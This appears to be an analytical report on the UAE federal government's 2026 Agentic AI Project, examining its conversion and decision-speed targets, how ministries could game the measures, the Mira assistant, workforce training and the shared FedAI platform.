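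The work was at an early stage. Participants discussed how to list and classify the strategic tasks of federal entities, which to convert first, and on what timetable. The state news agency's account, carried by Al Bayan, mentions no finished system. In October, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era*, Al Hashimi and the World Economic Forum opened a dialogue to write global principles for using agentic AI in strategy. The UAE is therefore helping to write principles for the kind of systems it is building.

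The workstream's motto is "human leads, AI enables", as worded in English in Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The December decree-law's limit on discretionary powers gives the motto some legal support, since choosing a national strategy is highly discretionary. Al Amir reported that the same law lets federal entities use AI in making decisions without each law having to be amended separately.

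The motto is hard to reconcile with the track's first target, a tenfold increase in the speed of complex decisions. A decision that now takes 100 days would have to take 10, including every meeting, consultation and approval. That is possible if most of the 100 days are spent waiting for reports. But if officials spend 20 of them arguing about what the country should do, they would have to cut that time by at least half. The government has not publicly defined a complex decision or said when timing begins, so a ministry could also appear faster by starting the count later.

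### What would it mean to double the accuracy of decisions?

The second target is a 100 per cent improvement in "decision accuracy and quality", according to Aletihad's report of Al Gergawi's speech. Aletihad gives no definition or baseline, and the accounts of the August workshop mention neither target. The table shows what four possible meanings would imply for a hypothetical ministry that now gets 60 of every 100 decisions right.

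| Possible meaning | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many right decisions | 120 out of 100 | Impossible unless the ministry is now right half the time or less |
| Half as many wrong decisions | 80 out of 100 | Someone must judge which decisions were right |
| Forecast errors half as large | For example, cost estimates that miss by 10 per cent instead of 20 | Covers predictions, not the choice of goals |
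| Twice the score on a quality index | Depends on the index | The government could design an index that is easy to double |

Forecast errors are the most practical of these. Before each decision, officials would write down what they expected it to cost, when it would take effect and how many people would use it, then compare these forecasts with what happened. For yes-or-no questions, they could use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who gives a project an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so halving the average would be a clear, checkable improvement.

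A good decision takes more than good forecasts. At the April 2025 meeting, the Cabinet heard that a housing programme had issued 9,468 loan decisions in three years against a target of 9,000. The target was therefore realistic, but the figure does not show whether loans were a better use of the money than building homes or subsidising rent. Ministers would also disagree about how to weigh cost against fairness, and scoring the options would not resolve that disagreement. A sound decision can also turn out badly through bad luck, so an assessment should consider what ministers knew at the time.

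The government could test whether AI improves forecasts by introducing it in some ministries a few months before others and comparing their forecasts on similar questions. People outside those ministries should score the forecasts, because the ministers have a stake in the result. Many policies will not have shown results by April 2028, when the two years end, so the comparison would have to rely on early outcomes such as costs and delays. It would also need records of how accurate forecasts were before ministries started using AI, which they will find hard to reconstruct later if they did not keep them.

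## What does moving half of government to agentic AI mean?

Moving half of the federal government to agentic AI could change how most people deal with the state, or change very little. The government does not appear to have published a definition of a converted service or a method for calculating the 50 per cent. Since April, it has also changed its description of what it will convert and how much the AI will do by itself.

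### How the wording has changed

When Sheikh Mohammed announced the project on 23 April 2026, he said the aim was to "transform 50% of UAE Government sectors and services within two years". According to a Dubai Media Office release, they would move to agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Elsewhere in the release, the office lists operations alongside sectors and services.

Later accounts used other combinations. In May, the government website Dubai Protocol described the target as half of "processes and services". By August, it was "operations, services, and tasks" in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In November, Sheikh Hamdan spoke of "sectors, services and processes", as quoted in Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

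| Date (2026) | Half of what? | What will it become? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | "sectors and services" | Agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making" | Dubai Media Office |
| 18 May | "services and operations" | "Agentic AI systems and operation models" | Dubai Media Office |
| May | "processes and services" | Models capable of "making decisions independently" | Dubai Protocol |
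| August | "operations, services, and tasks" | "agentic AI-driven models" | ANI |
| 25 November | "operations, services and procedures" | "models supported by Agentic AI" | Gulf News |
| 27 November | "sectors, services and processes" | Transformed "through Agentic AI" | Gokulan |

Some of this variation probably comes from translation. "Processes" and "procedures" may well stand for the same Arabic word, but "sectors" and "tasks" can't. A ministry could say it had moved a whole sector, such as health care, to agentic AI once a few agents were working in it, while a single office may have hundreds of tasks, such as checking a signature. Services are the easiest of these units to count, because the government already publishes a total for its digital services.

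The change in the third column matters more. In April and May, the plan was for the AI to act and decide independently. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November calls only for models "supported by" agentic AI. A service in which an officer decides every application with an agent's help would meet the November target but not the April one. The later wording therefore makes the target much easier to reach. It also fits better with the December decree-law, under which AI may assist a federal entity but not replace it.

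### What would count as a converted service?

The official accounts of the Cabinet meetings in April, May and November contain no test for whether a service has moved to agentic AI. There might be one in the UAE Code for Government Services and Zero Bureaucracy, which the Cabinet approved on the day of the announcement as a single model for designing federal services. However, the Dubai Media Office's summary of the code does not connect it to the 50 per cent target.

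Work permits illustrate why the programme needs a test for whether a service has been converted. An agent could answer applicants' questions, or check their documents and prepare a file for an officer. It could also approve ordinary applications itself and pass doubtful ones to staff. If it completed 200 of every 1,000 applications and staff handled the rest, the ministry might call the service converted even though most applicants would notice no difference. A usable definition would set the share of cases the agent must complete and how long it must maintain that share.

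The government would also have to settle on a fixed list of services at the start. Suppose an entity offers ten services and converts three, for a score of 30 per cent. If it then splits each of the three into a new application, a renewal and a replacement, it has converted nine services out of 16, or 56 per cent, without doing any more work. Abolishing unconverted services would also raise the score, which may be good for the public if the paperwork was pointless but wouldn't move any services to agentic AI.

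### Half of the services or half of the use?

Even with a good definition, the result depends on what the government counts. A hypothetical government has 100 services that handle 100,000 transactions a year. The ten busiest services handle 8,000 transactions each, together 80 per cent of the total. The next 40 handle 18 per cent, and the 50 least used handle 2 per cent.

| What the government converts | Score by services | Score by transactions |
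|---|---|---|
| The ten busiest services | 10% | 80% |
| Seven of the ten busiest | 7% | 56% |
| The 50 least used services | 50% | 2% |

A government that counted services could meet the target by converting the 50 least-used services, which handle only 2% of transactions. If it counted transactions instead, it could stop after converting the seven busiest services and leave the other 93 unchanged.

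According to the Dubai Media Office, the government reported 1,633 digital services and more than 308 million digital transactions for 2025. That is an average of about 189,000 transactions per service. If use were spread as in the example, the busiest 163 services would carry about 246 million transactions and the least used half only about 6 million. The government could then reach 50 per cent of services by moving only the least used half to agentic AI, which would leave about 302 million transactions unchanged.

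The actual spread may be more or less even than this. It is unlikely to be completely even, since many residents renew visas and few companies apply for the rarer industrial permits.

Counting transactions gives a one-minute renewal the same weight as a dispute that takes days. If staff spend one minute on each of 800,000 renewals a year and ten hours on each of 2,000 contested pension claims, the renewals take about 13,300 hours and the claims take 20,000. An agent that handled half of the pension work would then free as much staff time as one that handled three-quarters of the renewals.

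The government could report the shares of services, transactions and staff hours side by side. An entity would then find it much harder to look good on all three measures by choosing easy cases.

### Who has to convert what?

Mohammad Al Gergawi's taskforce is in charge of execution. It is probably the body that TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* calls the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, whose secretary-general is Haitham Al Rais.

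Below it are the five tracks that Al Gergawi presented in May, with the duties that Aletihad reported.

| Track | Leader | What it has to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi | Training for 80,000 federal employees |
| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama | Rules for adopting AI, approved systems and secure infrastructure |
| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi | 50 per cent of institutional operations, including personnel, finance, procurement and internal audit |
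| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi | Faster and more accurate decisions |
| Government services | Mohammed bin Tuleiah | 50 per cent of government services |

The tracks are clearer than the headline target because they set separate goals of 50 per cent for internal operations and for services. An entity with 40 public services and 60 internal operations, for example, would have to convert 20 services and 30 operations. Under a combined target, it could convert 50 operations and no services. The government has not said in its official statements whether it would count the project as a success if it met only one of the two goals. None of the tracks includes a goal of converting half of the sectors.

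According to the Dubai Media Office, the work falls to teams made up of ministers and the people who run each entity's services, operations and technology. These teams choose their own targets and indicators. A ministry knows its own work better than a central committee does, so it makes sense for the ministry to choose some of the measures. But if one ministry counts services and another counts tasks, nobody can combine their results into a single federal percentage.

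TradeArabia lists four stages: assessment and readiness, capability building, pilots and the launch of specialised agents, and full-scale rollout. The list comes from a presentation of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs' own plan, so other entities may follow a different one. But the project's first phase included much the same work as the first two stages, so pilots would belong to the second phase.

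Some entities seem to have started earlier. In June, 50 of them began 90-day sprints to build their own agents, according to Middle East AI News. A sprint is a fixed period in which a software team has to produce something that works. Ninety days is plenty of time to build a prototype that handles sample applications, but connecting it to live records, testing it on unusual cases and deciding who is responsible for its errors may take longer, particularly if several ministries hold the data.

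The Cabinet approved some of the groundwork for this in April. One policy makes digital records the official source of core data about services. Another requires entities to collect information once and share it securely, including with the governments of the emirates. If entities follow these policies, an agent could look up an applicant's details without asking for them again. Otherwise, it would have to work from the same scattered records that staff use now.

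The two institutions whose heads oversee and run the project have set themselves a higher target than the rest of government. The Presidential Court, which Sheikh Mansour heads, plans to convert 75 per cent of its services within two years. Al Gergawi's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions. Their results will be poor evidence of what other entities can do, because a ministry that mostly coordinates and writes papers does different work from one that inspects factories or pays pensions.

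### What are ministers rewarded for?

Ministers and directors general have strong personal reasons to adopt agents quickly. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that the government would assess them over the two years on their ability to adopt the change, their "speed in implementing the new standards", their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. He did not mention error rates, complaints or the quality of decisions, although the release promises a phased rollout based on "continuous performance and impact assessment".

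Ordinary staff are under pressure too, because the government is linking AI training to promotions, appointments and appraisals. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs have each created a "Top 3 AI Agents Award" for their employees. The ministry's award, for agents that deliver "measurable impact", is one of the few announced incentives tied to results.

There are good reasons to push this hard. Large organisations often leave new technology to their IT departments, which can't change the rules that make a service slow. A minister who leads the team can drop an unnecessary form or make two departments share their records. A short deadline also makes it harder to spend two years on studies. Al Gergawi told officials in May that he was confident the government would exceed 50 per cent, so they can't easily argue that the target is unrealistic.

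The same pressure encourages easy conversions. A director general with 20 services might spend 18 months converting one complicated benefit that thousands of families depend on. In that time, the same team could add an agent to ten simple forms and reach 50 per cent. If the director is judged on speed, the second choice is safer for their career, even if the first would do more good.

It also rewards ministries for relabelling existing services as agentic. The April release credits an earlier programme, Government Services 2.0, with introducing "proactive, data driven service delivery", and says that smart systems under the new project will perform tasks "proactively and accurately". Some services may therefore already use ordinary software to do much of what an outsider would expect of an agent. If a ministry's system already sends a renewal notice and issues the permit once the holder has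 paid, the ministry could have a language model write the notice and report the service as agentic, even though the applicant would get the same permit at the same speed.

No public evidence shows that any entity has done this, but officials use "agent" and "assistant" so loosely that outsiders would struggle to detect it. The simplest safeguard would be a record of what each service's software could do in April 2026, before the project began. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority could then pick converted services at random and follow real applications through them, although it reports to the Cabinet whose members it would be checking.

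### The targets in the November strategy

The Cabinet approved the Strategy for the Agentic AI Project on 25 November. WAM's text, which Gulf News carried, confirms the targets of cutting the time spent on government operations and on writing strategies by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. The strategy also repeats the 50 per cent conversion goal and the plan to train 80,000 employees, and it calls for at least 90 per cent of agentic systems to run on secure government infrastructure. Sheikh Mohammed's posts that day, as quoted by Al Bayan, announced the strategy without any of these figures.

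WAM's summary of the strategy gives no starting values, so it is unclear what the government will compare its results with. The 2025 figures are of little help because they cover the number of services, their use and user satisfaction, while the new targets concern time and accuracy.

Whether the government meets a target of halving the time depends on how it averages the reductions. Suppose a finance department pays invoices in two days and completes audits in 100, and agents cut these times to half a day and 75 days. The reductions are 75 and 25 per cent, so the department could report an average of 50 per cent and meet the target. But the total time for the two jobs fell from 102 days to 75.5, a reduction of only 26 per cent. The government would also have to say whether it measures how long the applicant waits or how long staff work, since an agent can reduce one without affecting the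 other.

The quality target has the same problem as the strategy track's goal of doubling accuracy. An office that already gets more than about 53 per cent of its documents right could not raise that share by 90 per cent. The government more likely means 90 per cent fewer errors, or a higher score on some index. The first would be a clear and very demanding goal. An office that now makes mistakes in 50 of every 1,000 documents would have to get down to five, and someone would have to check enough documents to confirm the reduction.

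The government may also have lowered an earlier target. In May, the strategy track's goal was to make complex decisions ten times as fast, a 90 per cent cut in time. The November target is to cut the time for developing strategies by at least 50 per cent. Both targets could still apply, because writing a strategy is different from deciding whether to adopt it. But if they describe the same work, the government now expects much less than it did in May.

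### Budget and results so far

No overall budget for the project appears to be public. The government has said that agents will reduce operating costs and that FedAI, the shared platform, will make them cheaper to develop. In November the Cabinet also added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies. The missing budget matters because an agent uses paid computing power on every case and staff still have to check some of its work, so a service can become more expensive even as it gets faster.

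The Government Annual Meetings would have been a natural place to present results. Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making* gave their dates as 8 to 10 November, a little over six months into the project. The Ministerial Council met during the event and reviewed progress on the government's AI and digital initiatives, along with energy, the labour market, biodiversity and other subjects. WAM's account, carried by Emarat Al Youm in *«الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية» يستعرض مستجدات تنفيذ المبادرات الحكومية* (2026), includes no figures on AI.

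Reports of the Council's earlier reviews were no more informative. On 1 July it discussed the project's timetable, objectives, stages and tracks, and proposed projects in areas such as cybersecurity and corporate governance, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). Neither that report nor WAM's summary of the first phase in September states how many services had moved to agents. Ministers may well have seen numbers that the government chose not to publish.

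Half of the government's 1,633 digital services is about 817. At a steady pace over 24 months, the government would have converted about 240 services by the time the Cabinet approved the strategy. A phased project should start more slowly, so a lower figure would not mean that it was failing. But if the government had converted none by then, it would have to convert about 48 services a month until April 2028 to reach the target.

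## What do the agents do, and what changes for staff and the public?

So far, the Agentic AI Project has mostly produced tools that help officials do their existing jobs. The government launched the project's first four agents at a retreat for senior officials on 20 May 2026. They cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Mira, the assistant for the public, will not open until March 2027.

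### The first four agents

The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes each agent's purpose in one sentence. It doesn't list the agents' inputs or outputs, so the two middle columns of the table are inferences from those purposes.

| Agent | Probable inputs | Probable output | Official wording on its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Purchase requests, supplier records, past contracts | Shortlists and draft documents | "supports procurement teams" |
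| Tax auditing | Tax returns and other records to check them against | Discrepancies for an auditor to examine | Improves "data verification and tax review processes" |
| Customer Happiness | The customer's question, official guidance, the customer's file | Information for the employee dealing with the customer | Gives staff "rapid access to vital information" |
| Technical support | Fault reports and system logs | Diagnoses, perhaps repairs | "manages IT services and assists technical teams" |

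On this wording, only the technical support agent might act by itself. That would be a sensible place to start, because staff can usually undo a password reset or a restarted server. The other three seem to help employees, who then make the decisions. Press reports sometimes made the agents sound more independent. The National (2026), for example, wrote later in May that officials had "unleashed AI agents to manage tax auditing, technical support and procurement".

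In tax auditing, it matters a great deal whether an agent only flags returns for auditors or also issues penalties. Suppose a tax authority receives 10,000 company returns, of which 200 contain a serious error. An agent that catches 90 per cent of the bad returns and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones would flag 180 bad returns and 490 good ones. Auditors would have only 670 returns to examine instead of 10,000, even though nearly three-quarters of the flagged companies did nothing wrong. If the agent issued penalties itself, it would fine those 490 innocent companies.

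An agent that only assists can still determine the outcome. If a ministry needs laptops and the procurement agent shortlists five of 60 suppliers, an official picks the winner, but the agent has already rejected 55 companies. Whether that matters depends on whether anyone reviews those rejections.

The official release describes the tax agent as "significantly improving" compliance and audit times. This is better read as a forecast, since the government published it at the launch, and The National (2026) reported that the agent "is expected to" bring these improvements. The release does not name the entities that use the four agents or give any figures on their work.

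### Other agents inside the government

The federal government already had an AI agent before these four, although the release calls them the nation's "first cohort". The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) had launched an assistant for personnel matters eight months earlier. It was meant to serve more than 50,000 federal employees, according to FAHR's *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025).

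Al Gergawi's figure of around 140 assistants at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs also dates from May. Such totals depend on what an organisation counts, as figures from the state oil company, ADNOC, show. Sultan Al Jaber, its chief executive and the country's industry minister, told the retreat that ADNOC had more than 115 agents in functions such as finance and auditing. He also said that the company had trained 20,000 employees to build agentic models for their own jobs, and that 3,000 of these models were in active use. The ministry's 140 assistants may be closer to these models, small tools that each help with one person's work.

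Al Jaber said the use of agentic AI was 80 per cent over the previous 90 days. The Dubai Media Office doesn't explain what this is a percentage of. If this is the share of employees who used an agent, they may have done so every day or only once in that period.

The UAE Ministry of Finance has published firmer figures for its call centre, which uses generative AI. In the first half of 2026 the centre resolved 97.11 per cent of enquiries at first contact and scored 95.43 per cent for customer happiness, against targets of 90 per cent for both. These are good results, but the centre could have beaten its targets because they were low or because it hired more people. Comparing the results with figures from before the centre adopted AI would be a better way to judge the tool's effect. It is also unclear whether the tool is connected to the Customer Happiness agent.

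The 90-day sprints that 50 federal entities began in June should produce more agents. The sprints were to focus on ten areas of internal work, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. Most of these areas are ordinary office functions, such as personnel, contracts, internal audit, press relations and building maintenance, but they also include legislative affairs.

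The entities were to choose operations partly by how many transactions they involve and how many people they affect, which somewhat discourages converting only services that hardly anyone uses. They were also to consider readiness, which includes clear written procedures, up-to-date data and the level of existing automation. This makes early failures less likely, but it also favours work that ordinary software already does fairly well, where an agent has less to add.

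### What people will be able to ask Mira

Sheikh Mohammed unveiled Mira to about 1,000 federal officials on 23 November 2026. He presented it as a single interface for all federal government services, on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. In a post on X reproduced by the Emirati news site 24, he wrote that Mira would answer questions about transactions, carry them out, coordinate with every entity involved and give people their official documents.

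His examples and those in TAG 91.1's *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services* include both simple questions and tasks that change something.

| Area | Looking something up | Getting something done |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | A child's marks and absences | Booking an appointment with a teacher |
| Health | Test results and appointments | Talking to a doctor by phone |
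| Identity | Questions about the Emirates ID card | Renewing a passport or ID card |
| Business | Targets and bonuses for employing citizens | Work permits, contracts and renewals |
| Pensions | Pension payments | No example given |

A chatbot could do the work in the middle column if it had a secure login and access to records. The government already has a chatbot, U-Ask, which people can use with UAE Pass, the national digital identity. The UAE Government's *U-Ask* page describes links between entities' systems that let the assistant offer personalised services. Mira can probably reuse some of this. The right-hand column is harder because Mira has to submit the correct application for the correct person.

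People will be able to speak to Mira in their own language. TAG 91.1, a radio station for Filipinos in the UAE, mentions Tagalog alongside English and Arabic. For a worker who reads neither Arabic nor much English, this could matter more than any gain in speed. It also creates new risks of error, since "my permit" could mean a residence permit or a work permit, and mistranslating "cancel" could be an expensive mistake.

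"All services" means federal services. The two largest emirates have their own apps, which people use to pay bills and renew vehicle registrations, among other things. Abu Dhabi's Tamm offers more than 1,200 services and DubaiNow offers 380, according to *Mira is a milestone* (Bin Bishr, 2026). The Cabinet has ordered federal entities to connect to Mira, but the order doesn't extend to the emirates, so a Dubai resident may still need two apps.

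### One request, two authorities

A café owner in Sharjah who wants to hire a cook living in Manila needs a work permit from the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation and an entry permit for the cook from the federal identity and immigration authority. These were the two most used digital services in 2022, with about 5.4 million and 4.9 million uses, according to the UAE Government's *Information and services* page.

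Today, the owner has to know that both permits exist and which comes first. Mohammed bin Tuleiah, who leads the public services track, said Mira would make this unnecessary. It would work out what a person needs, draw on records that government entities hold and prepare the documents, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026). The government has not published the technical steps, but the request would have to go roughly as follows.

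First, Mira has to establish who is asking. UAE Pass could confirm the owner's identity, but Mira must also check that the person logged in may act for the café, since a waiter with a valid login should not be able to hire staff in its name. The emirate of Sharjah normally issues the café's trade licence, so this check may need data from outside the federal government.

Mira then turns "I want to hire a cook" into two applications in the right order. It fills in the details the government already has about the café and asks the owner for the rest, such as the salary, the start date and the cook's passport. The owner checks the result and pays. Mira sends the first application to the ministry, where an agent, an employee or ordinary software decides it. If the ministry approves, Mira sends the second to the immigration authority.

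A request that succeeds only halfway is awkward to handle. If the immigration authority refuses the entry permit, the owner has paid for a work permit that she can't use. A shop can cancel a whole order itself, but here the ministry would have to cancel its permit because of another authority's decision, and perhaps refund the fee. A good design would include rules for this before the service opens. It would also tell the owner which authority refused and why, because she can't appeal against a decision without knowing who made it.

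### What consent does Mira need?

The published accounts of the launch don't appear to explain what permission Mira needs before it acts. Bin Tuleiah said Mira would process requirements "proactively", which could mean that it reminds someone to renew a passport, or that it starts the renewal without being asked.

The café owner's request alone requires several permissions. Logging in might be enough to let Mira read the café's records. Sending those records from one authority to another would need further permission, and submitting an application or taking a payment commits the owner to something. Accepting the terms once, when she installed the app, would be a weak basis for all of this. Mira could instead show her a summary of each application and its cost, and wait for her to confirm.

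The cook is also affected, because his passport details and perhaps his medical records would pass through Mira, although he lives abroad and probably has no UAE Pass. A similar issue arises when a parent asks about a 17-year-old's marks or test results.

Some actions are also much harder to reverse than others. Renewing an ID card a month early does little harm, but if an employer tells Mira to cancel a worker's residence permit, the worker may have to leave the country. People cancelled residence permits through digital services about 1.3 million times in 2022, so one mistake in 10,000 would mean about 130 mistaken cancellations a year. For such requests, Mira could notify the worker and wait some days before acting. Bin Bishr, commenting on the launch, likewise stressed that people should control their AI agents.

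### The rollout

The first services, from March 2027, will cover residence, identity documents, passport renewals, education and health. Many people need these services. Residence permit services alone were used about 5.7 million times in 2022, counting new permits, renewals and cancellations. Work permits are not on the first list, so the café owner may have to wait until later in the year.

The government aims to have every federal service on Mira by the end of 2027. Connecting all 1,633 digital services in ten months would mean adding about 163 a month. Al Gergawi said more than 1,000 people were working on improving services. The Cabinet has set up executive teams and given entities deadlines.

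But connecting a service to Mira is much easier than moving it to agentic AI. Mira could take a pension enquiry in conversation and pass it to an employee who handles it as before. If the government counted services like this as converted, it would reach 100 per cent by December 2027, four months before its deadline for reaching 50 per cent, without changing how any entity makes decisions.

### Service bundles and the time they save

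The government is also merging related services into bundles, so that a person makes one application instead of several. In the largest published example, the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology combined 15 services for industrial investors. Al Jaber said that some transactions now take five minutes instead of five days, that investors fill in no fields, down from 275, and that the ministry saves about 14,600 working hours a year.

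These savings come from redesigning the procedures, as the fuller account on 24 makes clear. The ministry asked investors what bothered them and cut its requirements. TAG 91.1 reported the savings in its story on Mira, which makes them look like a result of the assistant. But Al Jaber's account doesn't credit agents with any specific part of the savings, and a form with no fields mainly requires access to data that the government already holds. The hours saved equal the work of only eight full-time employees, at about 1,800 hours a year each.

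The Sheikh Zayed Housing Programme, which helps citizens build or buy a home, has a similar Housing Bundle of related services. Gulf News reported the Cabinet's review of the bundle but did not say that agents run it. Merging services, like splitting or abolishing them, changes the total on which the 50 per cent target is based.

The clearest promise for Mira itself is faster passport renewal. TAG 91.1 reported that renewing an Emirati passport would take two minutes instead of five, and one step instead of four. People would hardly notice saving three minutes every few years, so most of Mira's benefit would have to come from more complicated cases, like the café owner's, in which people now spend hours finding out what to do.

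### Training 80,000 employees

The government aims to train 80,000 people, many more than the 50,000 employees FAHR's assistant was to serve. The figures may differ because some federal entities run their own personnel systems.

On 27 November 2026 the government announced nine companies to help with the training. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists four from the UAE (Etisalat, Inception42, Presight and ai71) and five foreign ones (Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture). They will provide courses, labs and workshops at several levels, and the government is developing a learning platform that uses agentic AI. Ohood Al Roumi, the minister responsible for training, said the partners would help employees apply agentic AI in their daily work.

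These companies know the technology well, and most governments would struggle to teach it without them. But they also sell AI products or advice. An employee who learns to build agents on one company's software will tend to ask for that software later. A supplier also has little reason to teach people when an agent is the wrong tool, so someone without a product to sell should probably teach that part.

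The link to appraisals and promotion gives employees a personal reason to take the courses. But if the government rewards only certificates, staff may earn them without learning to check an agent's work. A better test would give employees ten files that an agent had prepared, three of them with errors, and count how many errors they found.

Staff will probably spend more of their time finding errors. For example, an officer who now handles 40 permit applications a day, 30 of them simple, might hand those 30 to an agent. The officer would then handle the ten difficult ones and check some of the agent's work, which would make the job more interesting but also more tiring. New employees would no longer have the simple cases on which their predecessors learned, so they would need to be given experience in another way.

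Staff may also have to maintain thousands of AI models. ADNOC has roughly one active employee-built model for every seven people it trained. At the same rate, 80,000 federal employees would build about 12,000. Someone would have to update each one when a rule changed, even after its builder had moved to another job.

### Will there be fewer jobs?

Officials describe the training as a way to strengthen the workforce. Sheikh Mansour said the aim was to empower the country's staff and use AI to improve the government's performance, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026). In the statements Ata reports, ministers neither promise to preserve the current number of jobs nor announce cuts. The December decree-law allows AI to assist a federal entity but not to replace it. This protects the entity's legal role, but the entity could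 keep that role while cutting staff.

An editorial in The National (2026) predicted that "humans will remain at the heart of public service" and would use faster tools. The newspaper has links to Sheikh Mansour, so its prediction is weak independent evidence. Outside experts have said more about convenience than about jobs. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, described to The National a personal AI "concierge" that would renew a driver's licence or change a health plan on request. In May he thought it could exist within a decade or sooner, and the UAE announced Mira six months later. No independent forecast of federal employment in the UAE appears to be public.

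The boldest claim about the trained employees is that 80,000 of them will produce as much as 800,000. The project's own target makes this hard to believe. If agents took over half of an employee's work completely, and the other half took as long as before, the employee could at most double their output. A tenfold increase would require agents to take over 90 per cent of the work, without employees spending any extra time checking it.

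It is also unclear what the government would do with ten times the output. The number of work permits depends on how many people companies hire, and the number of passports depends on how many citizens there are, so neither will grow tenfold just because officials work faster. Other work could expand a great deal, such as factory inspections, help for families with complicated problems, and answers to appeals. If the government moved staff into that work, the public could get better service from the same number of employees.

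Otherwise, higher output per employee means the government needs fewer employees. It could reduce numbers without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people retire or by ending contracts with outside firms that run call centres and process forms. The reduction would probably show up first in recruitment figures and contractors' accounts, and young Emiratis looking for a first government job might notice it before current employees do.

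## Where do the agents run, and who supplies the technology?

The government wants federal entities to build and run their agents on FedAI (the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem), a shared platform. It has named 17 companies as the first partners but hasn't said which of them will run the servers or which AI models the agents will use. The UAE can probably keep most of the data and machines in the country, but it will still depend on American companies for chips, and perhaps for the best models.

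Federal entities began connecting to FedAI before the Cabinet approved the platform on 25 November. The Ministerial Council reviewed the plan for it on 9 September. At its October meeting, the council discussed the results of linking ministries and other federal entities to the platform, according to Emarat Al Youm. The number of connected entities doesn't appear to be public, and a connection could be anything from a login to a working agent.

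### What does FedAI contain?

Al Bayan published the fullest description of FedAI on 27 November, but it explains what entities will get better than it explains the underlying technology. A ministry that licenses nurses, for instance, might want an agent to check their foreign degrees.

The ministry would start at the AI gateway, a single entry point where entities can look up approved suppliers, available products, existing uses and the requirements for connecting them. The government promises that approved products will work together. If they do, the ministry can skip much of the market research and compatibility testing it would otherwise do alone.

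Next, the agent needs a model. FedAI is to offer leading international models in what officials call a sovereign environment, and to host open models itself. An open model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can run a copy. A closed model runs on the systems of its developer or a cloud company, and users send requests to it. Al Bayan reports a specific promise of sovereign hosting for open models, but it is less clear where a nurse's file would go if the ministry chose a closed one.

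The accounts say that FedAI runs on secure government infrastructure but do not identify the data centres, their owners or the number of chips.

The platform is also supposed to let entities develop, approve and operate agents, so it presumably includes software for connecting a model to official records, limiting what it can do and testing it. This software may be harder for the government to replace than the model, because switching to another toolkit could mean rebuilding every agent, while switching models might take only a change of settings and a new round of tests.

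Finally, entities are to share solutions that work. A ministry that employs teachers could reuse the degree-checking agent, but it would have to supply its own rules and test cases. The two ministries would also need to agree on who maintains the agent. Otherwise, a change made for nurses could break the check for teachers.

Officials also present FedAI as an alternative to unregulated use of online AI tools. Reducing that use may be one of its most useful effects. An employee who pastes a nurse's passport into a public chatbot exposes her data even if official policy forbids it, and a convenient approved tool is likely to prevent this better than a ban.

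### The records that agents need

The published description of FedAI includes no shared database. The agents will depend for data on the two policies the Cabinet approved in April, one on digital records and the other on collecting information once.

The records policy gives digital records official status and provides for a guide to them and continuous checks on their quality, according to the Dubai Media Office. Records often conflict, so an agent needs an official source to determine which one to use, for example when a nurse's digital record and her scanned contract show different dates of birth.

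The data-sharing policy covers the federal and emirate governments and also the private sector, which most descriptions of the project leave out. A hospital could confirm the nurse's employment directly, for example, but a company might also gain access to official data about her. The summary promises clear rules and privacy safeguards but doesn't explain which companies could see which data.

When information is collected only once, a mistake also spreads further. If a clerk mistypes the nurse's date of birth today, other entities may still have the right one. With a single official record, every agent would repeat the error, and there would be no second copy to check it against. The nurse would need a quick way to correct the record, and the correction would have to reach every entity that had already relied on it.

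At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved guidance for entities to reuse existing tools, such as digital identity and digital wallets, and to avoid duplicating projects. FedAI extends this approach to agents.

### Why build one platform instead of fifty?

A shared platform should cost less, mainly because entities would not all pay for the same work. If 50 entities each spent 2 million dirhams on hosting and security tests, the total would be 100 million. A shared platform that cost 40 million to set up and 400,000 per entity to connect would cost 60 million. The saving would disappear if connecting each entity cost 1.2 million, which could happen if old databases needed a lot of repair. One large buyer can also negotiate better prices than 50 small ones. Gokulan reports that the government expects a saving, but the government has published no estimate.

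Security is harder to judge, because a shared platform can lower the average damage while making the worst case much worse. Suppose 50 entities run separate systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year. On average, attackers would get into 2.5 entities a year. If all 50 instead shared one well-defended platform with a 1 per cent chance, the average would fall to 0.5 a year, but a single break-in would expose all 50 at once.

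A break-in need not expose everyone's data if each entity has its own encryption keys and each agent can reach only the records it needs. Middle East AI News expects a common framework to help the government standardise how entities secure their agents. That is plausible, especially for small entities with few security specialists, but a mistake in the standard design would be repeated in every entity that used it.

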